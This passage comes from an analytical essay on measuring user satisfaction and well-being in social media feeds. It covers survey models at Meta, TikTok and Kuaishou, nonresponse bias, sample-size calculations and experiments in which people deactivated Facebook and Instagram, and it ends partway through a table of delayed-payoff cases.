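Weighting also can't correct for differences in response rates within a group. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) sets out the assumption behind such corrections, which is that among people with the same measured characteristics, how they feel is unrelated to whether they answer. Suppose instead that 125 of the 500 light users are pleased, and that pleased light users answer 6.4% of the time and the others 3.2%. The company would still receive 8 pleased answers and 12 others. The data would match the table,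 so the corrected estimate would still be 60%, but the true rate across both groups would be 52.5%.

Companies rarely know how satisfied users are if they don't answer surveys. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) estimates this for customer service, using a model that predicted satisfaction from conversation transcripts. The average was 3.62 for the 537 sessions with a survey answer and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. The researchers could check the model only against sessions with ratings, so the second figure depends on the model working equally well for people who gave none. On a feed, surveys could instead understate satisfaction if annoyed users are more likely to answer.

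Nonresponse can also distort an A/B test, even though the test assigns feeds at random. Suppose 100 pleased and 100 displeased people answer the survey in each half of a test. The new feed makes nobody happier, but four of the displeased people who get it stop answering. The share of pleased answers in that half rises from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%, which is larger than some of the gains companies report for their survey models.

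### Meta's interest survey for Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels, the short-video feed on Facebook. Each day, Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It weights the thousands of daily answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then labels each one a match or no match. A small model learns to predict that label from the main ranking model's predictions and other data on the user and the video.

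Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used to identify people's interests.

| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The task was hard enough that the old rule did slightly worse than always guessing "no match". The survey model missed 33.9% of the real matches, and its precision implies that it added false matches equal to another 38.5% of that number. These errors came to 28.5% of all videos, so real matches must have made up about 39% of the test. The old rule's figures give the same answer. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than the survey model.

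Meta modestly boosted videos with a high predicted match and demoted those with a low one. It also used the predictions at the retrieval stage to find more candidates that suited each person's interests. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and Meta says that retention also improved. If the effects on ratings are as large as reported, a question that few people answer made a noticeable difference to the feed. But Meta judged the feed by the same question whose answers it had trained the model to predict, so the ratings show a better match with interests, not whether people thought their time was better spent.

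### TikTok's model of complaints

TikTok had published a similar system in December 2024, aimed more at keeping bad videos out. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used two surveys. One asked users whether they liked a video. The other asked whether it was suitable for TikTok and, if not, why, with reasons such as sexual content, hatred, violence or spam. One model predicted the answers, and another predicted whether a person would answer, so that TikTok could weight the answers it got. A person's record of answering earlier surveys was among the most useful inputs to the second model.

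Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For the survey about liking, weighting raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of respondents who had been least likely to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. That is encouraging, but the test included only people who answered, so it can't show how well the model predicts for those who never do.

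A feed also has to rank videos for each person, and TikTok couldn't test this against its surveys because too few people had answered about several videos. Yu and colleagues instead checked the satisfaction model against likes, shares and favourites, and the other models against reports and dislikes. This meant judging the rankings by behavioural signals, which the surveys were supposed to improve on.

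The final satisfaction model scored 0.717 on that test, compared with 0.772 on survey answers from different people. The two scores measure different things, but one would expect a gap if the model succeeded partly by telling easily pleased users from fussy ones, which doesn't help to order anyone's feed. When the researchers selected inputs for one part of the model, the three most important were language, region and device. These are usually the same for every video a person sees, so they can affect the order only in combination with something about the video.

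TikTok's formula adds the predicted survey answers, each with its own weight, to the scores for likes, follows and other actions. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate of "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. Correcting for nonresponse could change such results a lot. In a test of the weighted model, complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44% in the raw answers and by 3.9% in the corrected ones.

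### Kuaishou's separate path for survey answers

Li and colleagues worked on a problem with training a company's main ranking model directly on survey answers. With one answer for every 10,000 views, the model can fit the clicks well while learning almost nothing from the survey answers.

Their solution was to train a small, reserved part of the model on survey answers and the main part on clicks and viewing time. Each part can use what the other has learned without overwriting it. A further step trains the main ranking to put videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. This step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. When the researchers removed each component in turn, performance fell most without the small set of survey-trained adjustments in the model's lower layers.

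The question was "Are you satisfied with this video?", and users could answer that they were satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. A seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app gave these results:

| Outcome | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

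The gains in satisfaction are so small that a change in who answers could explain them. Li and colleagues also report that the rate of positive and negative answers to the questionnaire rose by 1.6% in one setting and 1.7% in the other. In most of these comparisons, that rate apparently changed more than satisfaction did.

Li and colleagues checked that their questionnaire measured satisfaction by comparing the answers with behaviour. Videos that people called satisfying had more positive behaviour than usual, and unsatisfying ones had less, which shows that people weren't answering at random. But this agreement is odd support for using the survey to correct behavioural data, because a survey that agreed perfectly with clicks would be useless. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta instead counted low overlap with engagement in their survey's favour, but random answers would have low overlap too.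 A survey adds information where it disagrees with behaviour, and neither check shows whether the survey answers are right in those cases.

In a follow-up, *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for those disagreements in behavioural data. One video may rank high on predicted viewing time and low on predicted likes, while another ranks in the middle on both. The researchers trained a model to be less certain about such conflicting cases and to give them more weight in learning. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with how far the behavioural ranking departed from the questionnaire ranking. Behavioural data can therefore sometimes be used to identify where it is a poor guide, though not to work out what the person would have said.

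When Shao and colleagues added their method to the questionnaire system, the share of cases in which a satisfying video came first rose from 48% to 53% in offline data. For the live test, they reported small increases in viewing, likes and retention but no questionnaire results, so the test doesn't establish that users were more satisfied.

Survey answers improved and use rose in every deployment that reported both. Companies have more reason to launch and describe a survey model that improves both than one that makes people happier but reduces viewing time, so these papers can't show how often making people happier reduces viewing time. They do show that a company can get useful information from very sparse answers.

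### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

One platform told the 2024 workshop that its survey models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Such predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Cunningham and colleagues add that better results are possible in some cases.

If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a model with a correlation of 0.2 would pick the item a person prefers from a random pair 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

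A recommender has more than two items to choose from, which helps. If an item's prediction is z standard deviations above average, the person's answer will be, on average, r × z standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation. The expected gain from choosing the item with the highest prediction is therefore

gain = r × (average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution)

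With ten items to choose from, perfect knowledge would gain an average of 1.54 SD over a random choice, and the survey model gains 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.31 SD. The table also includes a better model with a correlation of 0.4, which is roughly what Meta's accuracy figures for Reels imply if both the predictions and the answers are treated as yes or no.

| Items to choose from | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain with perfect knowledge |
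|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.56 SD |
| 10 | 0.31 SD | 0.62 SD | 1.54 SD |
| 100 | 0.50 SD | 1.00 SD | 2.51 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.65 SD | 1.30 SD | 3.24 SD |

With a correlation of 0.2, four-fifths of the possible improvement is out of reach, which is a large capability limit. But the remaining gain is still 0.31 SD. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, engagement ranking raised people's wish to see such tweets by only 0.06 SD over chronological order. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is calculated and the second comes from an experiment with real feeds, but it suggests that even a weak survey model could be worth using.

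Real feeds will usually gain less than the table suggests. The survey prediction is only one term in the formula, and the other terms often favour different items. Part of the 0.2 may also come from differences between people, as in TikTok's case, and these don't help to order one person's feed. The bottom row is especially doubtful, because the item with the highest prediction out of a thousand may be one the model has greatly overestimated, especially if it resembles nothing in the survey data. Rohin Shah raised this worry in the 2019 forum thread.

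But a single survey answer is a noisy measure of what someone thinks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people answer at random. If two answers from the same person about the same item had a correlation of only 0.5, a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with single answers would have a correlation of 0.2 / √0.5, or 0.28, with the person's settled opinion. The gain from ten items would then be 0.44 SD of settled opinion.

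Whether more answers would help depends on why the predictions are weak. A small model that combines a few dozen engagement predictions may have learned nearly all it can from 50,000 answers. New information, such as what the video is about or what the person had meant to do that evening, could then improve the model more than another 50,000 answers would. But answers remain scarce for unusual content and unusual people. Several platforms at the workshop found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics, and thought they might need extra surveys where it did badly.

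### What the question measures

The survey answers to be predicted depend on which question is asked. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make others angry. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" also drew different answers. People may be more willing to say that a post has a bad effect on others than on themselves.

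Another problem with five-point scales is that users mostly choose 4 or 5. A fifteen-second clip can easily be "worth your time", and if users say so about nearly every video, their answers don't distinguish an adequate video from an excellent one. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that someone who would have given most videos a 4 has to make finer distinctions between them.

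Bakhshi and colleagues compared answers to three survey questions on a large platform in 18 countries: whether a video was worth the person's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for similar posts. Each question received between 58,872 and 76,263 answers. After averaging each person's answers by type of content, they found that answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. The paper's confidence intervals for these correlations don't contain them, so either the correlations or the intervals are wrong.

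For videos on learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, answers to the question about returning agreed more with answers about "worth your time" (0.69) than with answers about interest (0.55). For videos on celebrities, technology and fashion, they agreed more with answers about interest (0.65) than about "worth your time" (0.51). Someone may be very interested in celebrity videos without thinking them worth the time. A company that asks about interest, as Meta does for Reels, is therefore likely to recommend more celebrity videos than a company that asks about worth.

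Companies can also choose survey questions that produce the answers they want. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had tried different wordings until they found one that matched their existing measures of quality. This can let a company justify a controversial demotion with a harmless-sounding question. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. Choosing questions this way can serve users well. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. But a company could also choose a question whose answers favour whatever keeps people watching.

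Even an honest answer to a well-chosen question is about only one item, and people can like an item without being better off for having seen it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. That person might well tell Meta that such a video matches their interests "a great deal", and the model would then recommend more like it.

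Answers about individual items also don't show how users judge the evening as a whole. Ben, the invented user who watches six items and wants only two, might call all six good even though he regrets having stayed, and questions about single videos wouldn't reveal that regret. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their survey captures the value of one recommendation and misses the session around it.

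### Complaints, controls and deliberate skipping

Companies also receive unprompted complaints, which are rare but informative. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on clicks on the small cross that hides a post, and used the predicted dislikes in ranking. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, answers to the "worth your time" survey question improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10% less common. Sparse negative feedback can therefore improve a feed by users' own account, at least when a company chooses to collect and use it.

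Complaints come from whoever decides to complain, not from a randomly chosen group as in a random survey. Some people report posts to harm an opponent, sometimes in organised groups. Platforms respond by limiting how much complaints count or by scoring how trustworthy each complainer is.

Few people use controls of this kind, but how few depends partly on the app's design. One platform at the workshop had increased participation up to tenfold with measures such as prompting people or showing a control on every item. So a company whose buttons are hard to find can't assume that its users would never use them more.

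People also try to steer their feeds through ordinary use of the app. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Many deliberately skipped, liked or searched for things to teach the algorithm. Some wanted more variety, so they might swipe quickly past a kind of video they normally enjoy because they had seen too much of it lately.

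The interviews can't show how common deliberate skipping is among all users, but they do show that platforms already record some considered feedback. However, the log doesn't distinguish a deliberate skip from one made out of boredom. The recommender may therefore treat skipped cat videos as a sign of a lasting loss of interest, when the person only wanted something else that day.

### Do language models make feedback denser?

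Language models might help by letting people say what they want in ordinary words and by reading or describing items before anyone has seen them. Participants at the 2024 workshop hoped for both, but they doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

Several platforms have since tried written requests. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can start a post with "Dear Algo" and say what they want more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the tool on 11 February 2026. Its examples include asking for more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a television series the user hasn't caught up on. Instagram had introduced a tool, Your Algorithm, in December 2025, and Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* dates another Threads feature, Your Algo, to 16 June 2026. Social Media Today mentions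 similar efforts at YouTube and X, where users can refine their interests through the chatbot Grok.

A written request can express things that clicks can't, such as a wish to see less of something one always clicks on, but its usefulness depends largely on how the platform handles it. A Dear Algo request lasts up to three days, according to a post by Threads head Connor Hayes quoted in Social Media Today, so keeping a preference active for a year would take about 120 requests. The alternative is to engage with the posts the request brings up, which should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*.

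That arrangement suits the basketball fan but is less useful to someone whose impulses conflict with their considered wishes, because the feed goes back to following engagement when the request expires. A person might ask for less political anger, get three calmer days, and then see the anger return because they still click on it. A time limit is reasonable because a careless request could otherwise spoil a feed for months. Social Media Today suggests that Meta may also fear that people would ruin their feeds and stop using the app.

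These launches show that platforms can act on written requests, but not that users end up with better feeds. To test that, a company would have to offer the tool to a random group of users and survey everyone in the test, including those who never write a request. Comparing people who use the tool with people who don't would mislead, because those who write requests probably differ from the rest in what they want and how much they care.

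Using a language model to predict survey answers from content avoids the problem that few people respond. The model could identify from a video's transcript that it explains how to fix a brake, even if nobody has watched it yet. This should help most with new or unusual items, for which engagement predictions have little data, and it could make quality scores cheaper to produce. Outside researchers have already used language models to re-rank people's feeds.

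If a company has 100,000 real survey answers and a language model predicts a billion more, the company still has only 100,000 direct judgements from its users. The new predictions can be better than the old ones if the model is better at analysing the videos. But it can't predict what a particular person thinks without information about that person, and using their watch history brings back all the difficulties of inferring preferences from behaviour.

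The customer-service study had an advantage because its model could read what customers had written about their problems, while most people who watch a video write nothing. To show that a language model does better on a feed, a company would need to compare the model's predictions with survey answers it had never seen, and separately measure how well it ranks different videos for the same person. Meta has said that it is exploring language models for Reels, but its gain in accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5% came from the smaller survey model it already had.

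## Can a company measure whether its feed makes people better off?

People can like every video they watch and still regret the evening. To learn whether its feed is good for them overall, a company therefore has to ask about their lives, for instance how often they felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. These questions are as easy to ask as questions about single videos, but the answers are much harder to learn from. Well-being changes slowly, and work, health and family usually affect it more than a feed does. Each answer also comes after thousands of items and doesn't show which ones mattered.

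### Which of nine thousand clips did it?

Suppose someone watches a hundred clips a day for three months and then reports feeling slightly better. From that one report, the company can't tell which of the 9,000 clips helped, if any did.

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model to show why it is hard to tell which recommendations changed a user's satisfaction. In the model, "Choc" items are immediately appealing but gradually lower the user's satisfaction with the service, while "Kale" items are less appealing but raise it. The recommender observes engagement but not satisfaction, and engagement depends on both the item and how satisfied the user already is.

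A running score p sums up what the user has seen. After each item, the score shrinks by a tenth, then rises by 1 for Kale or falls by 1 for Choc. Satisfaction s, which lies between 0 and 1, is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25p))

Engagement averages 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale, so Choc always gets more engagement in the moment. With these values, which Mladenov and colleagues used in a simulation, different feeds lead to these long-run averages:

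| Feed | Satisfaction | Engagement per item |
|---|---|---|
| Only Choc | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Half Choc, in random order | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| One-third Choc, in random order | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| Only Kale | 0.92 | 1.8 |

A recommender that maximised immediate engagement would show only Choc and would end up with less than a quarter of the engagement of the one-third feed. So even a company that cares only about how much people use its feed has reason to learn about slow effects.

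When satisfaction is 0.5, showing Choc instead of Kale immediately gains 3 units of engagement. It also lowers satisfaction at the next item by about 0.12, which reduces engagement with that item by roughly 0.5 units if a third of the later items are Choc. This loss shrinks by about a tenth with each further item and adds up to between 4 and 5 units, so Choc was the wrong choice. But the loss is spread over many items, and on each one it is no larger than the ordinary random variation in a single response.

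Real satisfaction probably changes much more slowly than in the example. Mladenov and colleagues say a recommender's choices can affect up to 10,000 or even 100,000 later steps, and they cite earlier work in which changing the number and quality of ads altered people's clicking over several months. If the effect in the example lasted about 10,000 items instead of about ten, the same total loss would come to 0.0005 units per item, a thousandth of the random variation.

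Mladenov and colleagues then made the recommender's estimate of satisfaction noisy. The learning algorithm could hardly tell the long-run values of Choc and Kale apart except when satisfaction was very high. It did better when it had to show the same kind of item three or five times in a row, in some cases nearly twice as well, because the effects of repeated choices add up. A company can take this idea much further by giving one large group the same feed for months and comparing it with another group.

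A real company faces a harder problem than the one in the model because it doesn't know in advance which clips are Kale. The model also assumes that dissatisfied users engage less, so their dissatisfaction eventually affects the data. If a feed makes someone's life worse but they use it as much as before, the company will learn this only by asking.

### How many people a company has to ask

Random assignment makes other influences on well-being, such as illness and family quarrels, about equally common in both groups. These influences still make people's answers vary, so the company needs enough answers to detect the feed's effect.

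With n answers in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD, which is how far chance alone typically moves it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. This requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, which gives

answers needed per group = 2 × 2.8² / effect² ≈ 16 / effect²

The last column assumes that 5% of the people who receive an invitation answer.

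| Effect to detect | Answers per group | Invitations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,400 | 128,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 | 3.2 million |

Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many answers. A platform with a billion users could send 6.4 million invitations without much trouble. A site with 2 million users would get 50,000 answers per group even if it invited everyone, so it couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than 0.018 SD. A company can reduce the number of people it needs by asking them both before and after the experiment and adjusting for how they felt at the start. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, it needs about half as many people.

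Nonresponse bias can easily be as large as effects this small. If a new feed leads 1% of the people who would have answered the survey to ignore it, and they are one standard deviation (SD) less happy than average, the average among those who answer rises by about 0.01 SD even though nobody is happier.

A very large platform can therefore find out whether one whole feed is better for people than another. In the video app from the first example, it could compare feeds with survey weights of 1 and 3. But each comparison takes months and shows only which of two feeds is better.

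The company can't use well-being answers to choose individual clips. If a better feed raises well-being by 0.05 SD over 9,000 clips, each clip contributes an average of about 0.0000056 SD. Detecting that would take about 520 billion answers per group, roughly sixty times the world's population.

But an occasional large test could show whether a measure that is easier to collect can be trusted. If a feed that gives more weight to predicted "worth your time" answers also leaves people better off after six months, the company has some reason to use those answers in everyday ranking. One platform at the 2024 workshop suggested another intermediate measure, asking people about a whole session. Their answers would be closer to a measure of well-being than answers about one video, and a feed could affect them more easily than it could affect general well-being.

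### What Facebook and Instagram found when they asked

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about changes it had made to promote "meaningful social interactions". It compared users who had the changes with a holdout group that had spent six months without them, and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues cite the result from leaked internal company documents. If Facebook divided the sample evenly, it could have reliably detected an effect of about 0.018 SD. That makes the result fairly good evidence that these changes had little average effect on the people surveyed. Facebook didn't test a feed designed around well-being, so the result doesn't show that such a feed would have had little effect.

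Other internal results were similar. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. Even satisfaction with the product was hard to change. In one holdout test, the "meaningful social interactions" changes raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Other large tests of how people felt about the news feed had barely significant or insignificant results. A 2020 Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

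Platforms had more success with narrower questions. One told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found general well-being quite difficult to improve. In 2020 Instagram compared its users with a holdout group that hadn't received recent changes, and found that the changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common. A company can learn a good deal from such questions, but only about harms it already knows to ask about, so it won't learn from them that people are sleeping badly or seeing less of their friends.

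### Changing the whole feed during an election

The best-known public experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta and outside academics altered the feeds of adults who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they replaced the usual ranking with chronological order. Over three months, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

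In a second experiment, about 23,000 Facebook users got feeds without reshared posts (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In a third, researchers showed 23,377 users about one-third less content from people and pages that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization.

These experiments provide very little evidence about well-being, though people sometimes cite them to show that feeds do little harm. The outcomes listed in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) are political: polarization, knowledge of the news, trust in institutions and voting. Chronological order is also a poor stand-in for a feed that serves people well. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. If one of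 those changes helped people and the other hurt them, the average effect could be close to zero even though the feed affected them.

Neil Malhotra, an academic who worked on the experiments, points out in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people who get a less engaging feed spend the time on something else, such as cable television or other forums. He also says the findings apply only to the algorithms as they were in the autumn of 2020. The experiments do show that a platform can change whole feeds for tens of thousands of people and survey them months later, and the platform could have asked those people how their lives were going.

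### Paying people to leave

Other researchers have removed the feed altogether. Meta has done this internally too, but academics ran the largest experiments with published results.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate. Those who left gained an hour a day and spent more time offline, both with friends and family and watching television alone. An index of their well-being, covering happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

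Two of the same economists later worked with Meta on a much larger experiment. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five further weeks away. Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

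| Platform | Improvement in emotional state | Chance of so large a result if there were no effect | After allowing for 61 outcomes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.060 SD | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Instagram | 0.041 SD | 0.016 | 0.139 |

The last column matters because anyone who tests 61 outcomes will probably find a few that look significant by luck. The Facebook result is significant by the standard the researchers set in advance, and the Instagram result isn't.

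Leaving Facebook raised happiness as much as if about 5 in 100 people had moved up one step on the answer scale, such as from "sometimes" to "often". A review that Allcott and colleagues cite found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

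These estimates are smaller than those from earlier studies, which averaged 0.11 SD when weighted by precision. The earlier results varied widely. One experiment with 140 people found an improvement of 0.47 SD after a week off social media, and another with 151 people found 0.02 SD after a week off Facebook. By the formula above, a study with 70 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.48 SD or more. When a study this small finds a statistically significant effect, its estimate is likely to be too high, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

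### What leaving shows about ranking

If removing Facebook entirely improves well-being by only 0.06 SD, a company might take that as the most it could gain from better ranking. A ranking change that removed a fifth of the problem would then gain 0.012 SD, and detecting it would take about 110,000 answers per group.

A better feed could raise well-being by more than 0.06 SD, because leaving Facebook also means giving up whatever was good about it. If news from friends raised a person's well-being by 0.10 SD and everything else in the feed lowered it by 0.16 SD, leaving would gain 0.06 SD, while a feed that kept only the news from friends would gain 0.16 SD. About 80% of the 2018 participants who had left agreed that it had been good for them, but they were also more likely than others to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less.

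The result also depends on what people do instead. Allcott and colleagues tracked the phones of some participants in 2020 and found that about three-quarters of the time saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. If every app had an equally harmful feed, switching from one to another would show no effect.

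People's survey answers and choices can also give conflicting evidence about whether they are better off. The median participant in 2018 wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Four weeks away improved people's reported well-being, but they still wanted fairly large sums to stay off it. Perhaps the survey missed something they valued, such as keeping up with the news, since those who left knew less about it. Or perhaps they were reluctant to be the only one to leave. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that many people use social media because others do.

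Correlations between well-being and use, which a company could calculate from its existing logs and one survey, are an unreliable substitute for experiments. Allcott and colleagues calculated them from their 2020 data, both by comparing different people and by following the same people over time. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. A low mood may lead someone to scroll more, and a new baby may make someone happier but leave them no time to scroll.

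### Experiments without the platform's help

Outside researchers can now change feeds through browser extensions without the company's permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then changed where those posts appeared in 1,256 people's feeds. This changed how people felt about the other party, though the much longer experiments of 2020 had found no such effect. The effects of targeting particular content may be easier to detect than those of changing the whole feed, as the platform that reduced unwanted contact also found.

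*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. These allow a fairer comparison than chronological order does, because their designers meant them to be better for people or society. Of the 17,095 people who installed the study's extension in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. That leaves about 1,340 people for each algorithm and 2,680 in the control group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.09 SD for one algorithm or 0.06 SD for all five combined. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make somewhat smaller effects detectable. But leaving Facebook altogether improved well-being by only 0.06 SD, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a worthwhile gain from better ranking.

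Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned field experiment across many countries, following pilots with 894 people in three of them.

### What a null result can miss

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed lowers well-being by 0.2 SD for 5% of its users and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.01 SD, and the company needs 160,000 answers per group to detect it. If it knew who those users were, 400 answers per group would be enough. But it has to find them first, and if it checks enough groups, some will appear harmed by chance. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, while every other group gained less than half as much. This fits earlier fears about Instagram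 and young women, but the researchers hadn't specified the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

The large American experiments also provide little evidence about children. Meta's experiments in 2020 enrolled only adults, although much of the public concern is about adolescents. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that the direct and indirect harms to them may be large enough to have contributed to the decline in adolescent mental health across many Western countries in the 2010s. An experiment in which individual adults leave Instagram for five weeks cannot test that claim.

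An experiment on individuals also misses effects that reach them through other people. In the chronological feed experiment, participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends saw and passed on. The people who make content also respond to ranking. Suppose a platform halves the reach of angry rants for 1% of its users. Someone who makes these rants loses 0.5% of their audience and carries on as before. If the platform did this for all users, that person would lose half their audience and might start making something else. The experiment would measure the benefit of seeing fewer rants but miss any benefit of people making fewer of them.

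To capture effects of this kind, a company could change the feed for whole cities. The estimates would be less precise, because people in the same city resemble one another. Suppose the company surveys 1,000 people in each of 200 cities, and 1% of the variation in well-being is between cities. Its 200,000 answers then provide only as much information as about 18,000 independent ones, and the smallest effect it can reliably detect rises from 0.013 to about 0.042 standard deviations. Content producers with audiences in many cities would still have little reason to change what they make.

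An experiment lasting six weeks or even six months may miss effects that come from a feed gradually changing people's habits or friendships. Longer experiments can detect slower effects, but people drop out, and those who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other.

### The case that the effects are small

The simpler reading of a null result is that feeds make little difference to most people's well-being. With enough hidden groups, indirect effects and delays, one can explain away any null result. The margin of error in the 2020 Facebook experiment was only about 0.03 SD either way, so a large average effect on those participants over those weeks is very unlikely. Much larger differences in well-being are common. In the same sample, people earning between $50,000 and $100,000 were 0.16 SD better off emotionally than those earning less than $50,000, and Republicans were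 0.48 SD better off than Democrats.

Some patterns expected of a harmful feed also didn't appear. If more exposure does more harm, heavy users should gain the most from leaving, but in the 2020 experiment they didn't gain detectably more than lighter users. The 2018 experiment had suggested that people who felt worse at the start benefited more, but the larger 2020 experiment didn't confirm this. Participants at the 2024 workshop disagreed about how common hidden groups are. Several platforms often saw large differences by country, age and amount of use, while others found that most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on nearly everyone.

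Indirect effects could also make the benefit of leaving Facebook larger or smaller than in the experiments. If all of a person's friends left too, they might meet more often, or they might lose touch.

The evidence favours small average effects on adults' well-being over a few weeks. But less than 1% of the people Meta invited in 2020 completed the experiment, and people who agree to leave Facebook for $25 a week may be those who get the least from it or those who most want help to stop. A small average effect can still matter to a company with so many users. If 5 in every 100 people moved up one step on the happiness scale, that would be 5 million people on a platform with 100 million users.

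## When does a company gain from its users' well-being?

A company has a commercial reason to build a feed that improves its users' well-being only if people who are better off also come back more, stay longer or attract more advertising. If a better feed raised well-being by 0.05 SD, the company's accounts would reflect the gain only through changes in return visits, time spent and advertising revenue.

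Optimists think that a company's interests and its users' interests coincide in the long run. A company most wants users who will still be there next year, and clicks matter to it mainly as a means of keeping them. A feed of disappointing videos may win clicks this week, but people tire of it and leave. A company that looks far enough ahead should therefore want roughly what its users want on reflection.

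Companies care about more than clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores even though this reduces engagement somewhat, at least at first. It is harder to show that people leave feeds that serve them badly.

### Changes that paid off late

Four cases from YouTube and Facebook support the optimists. Cunningham and colleagues collected the first three, and the fourth comes from *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes an account by Meta's data scientists.

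| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time, not clicks alone | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
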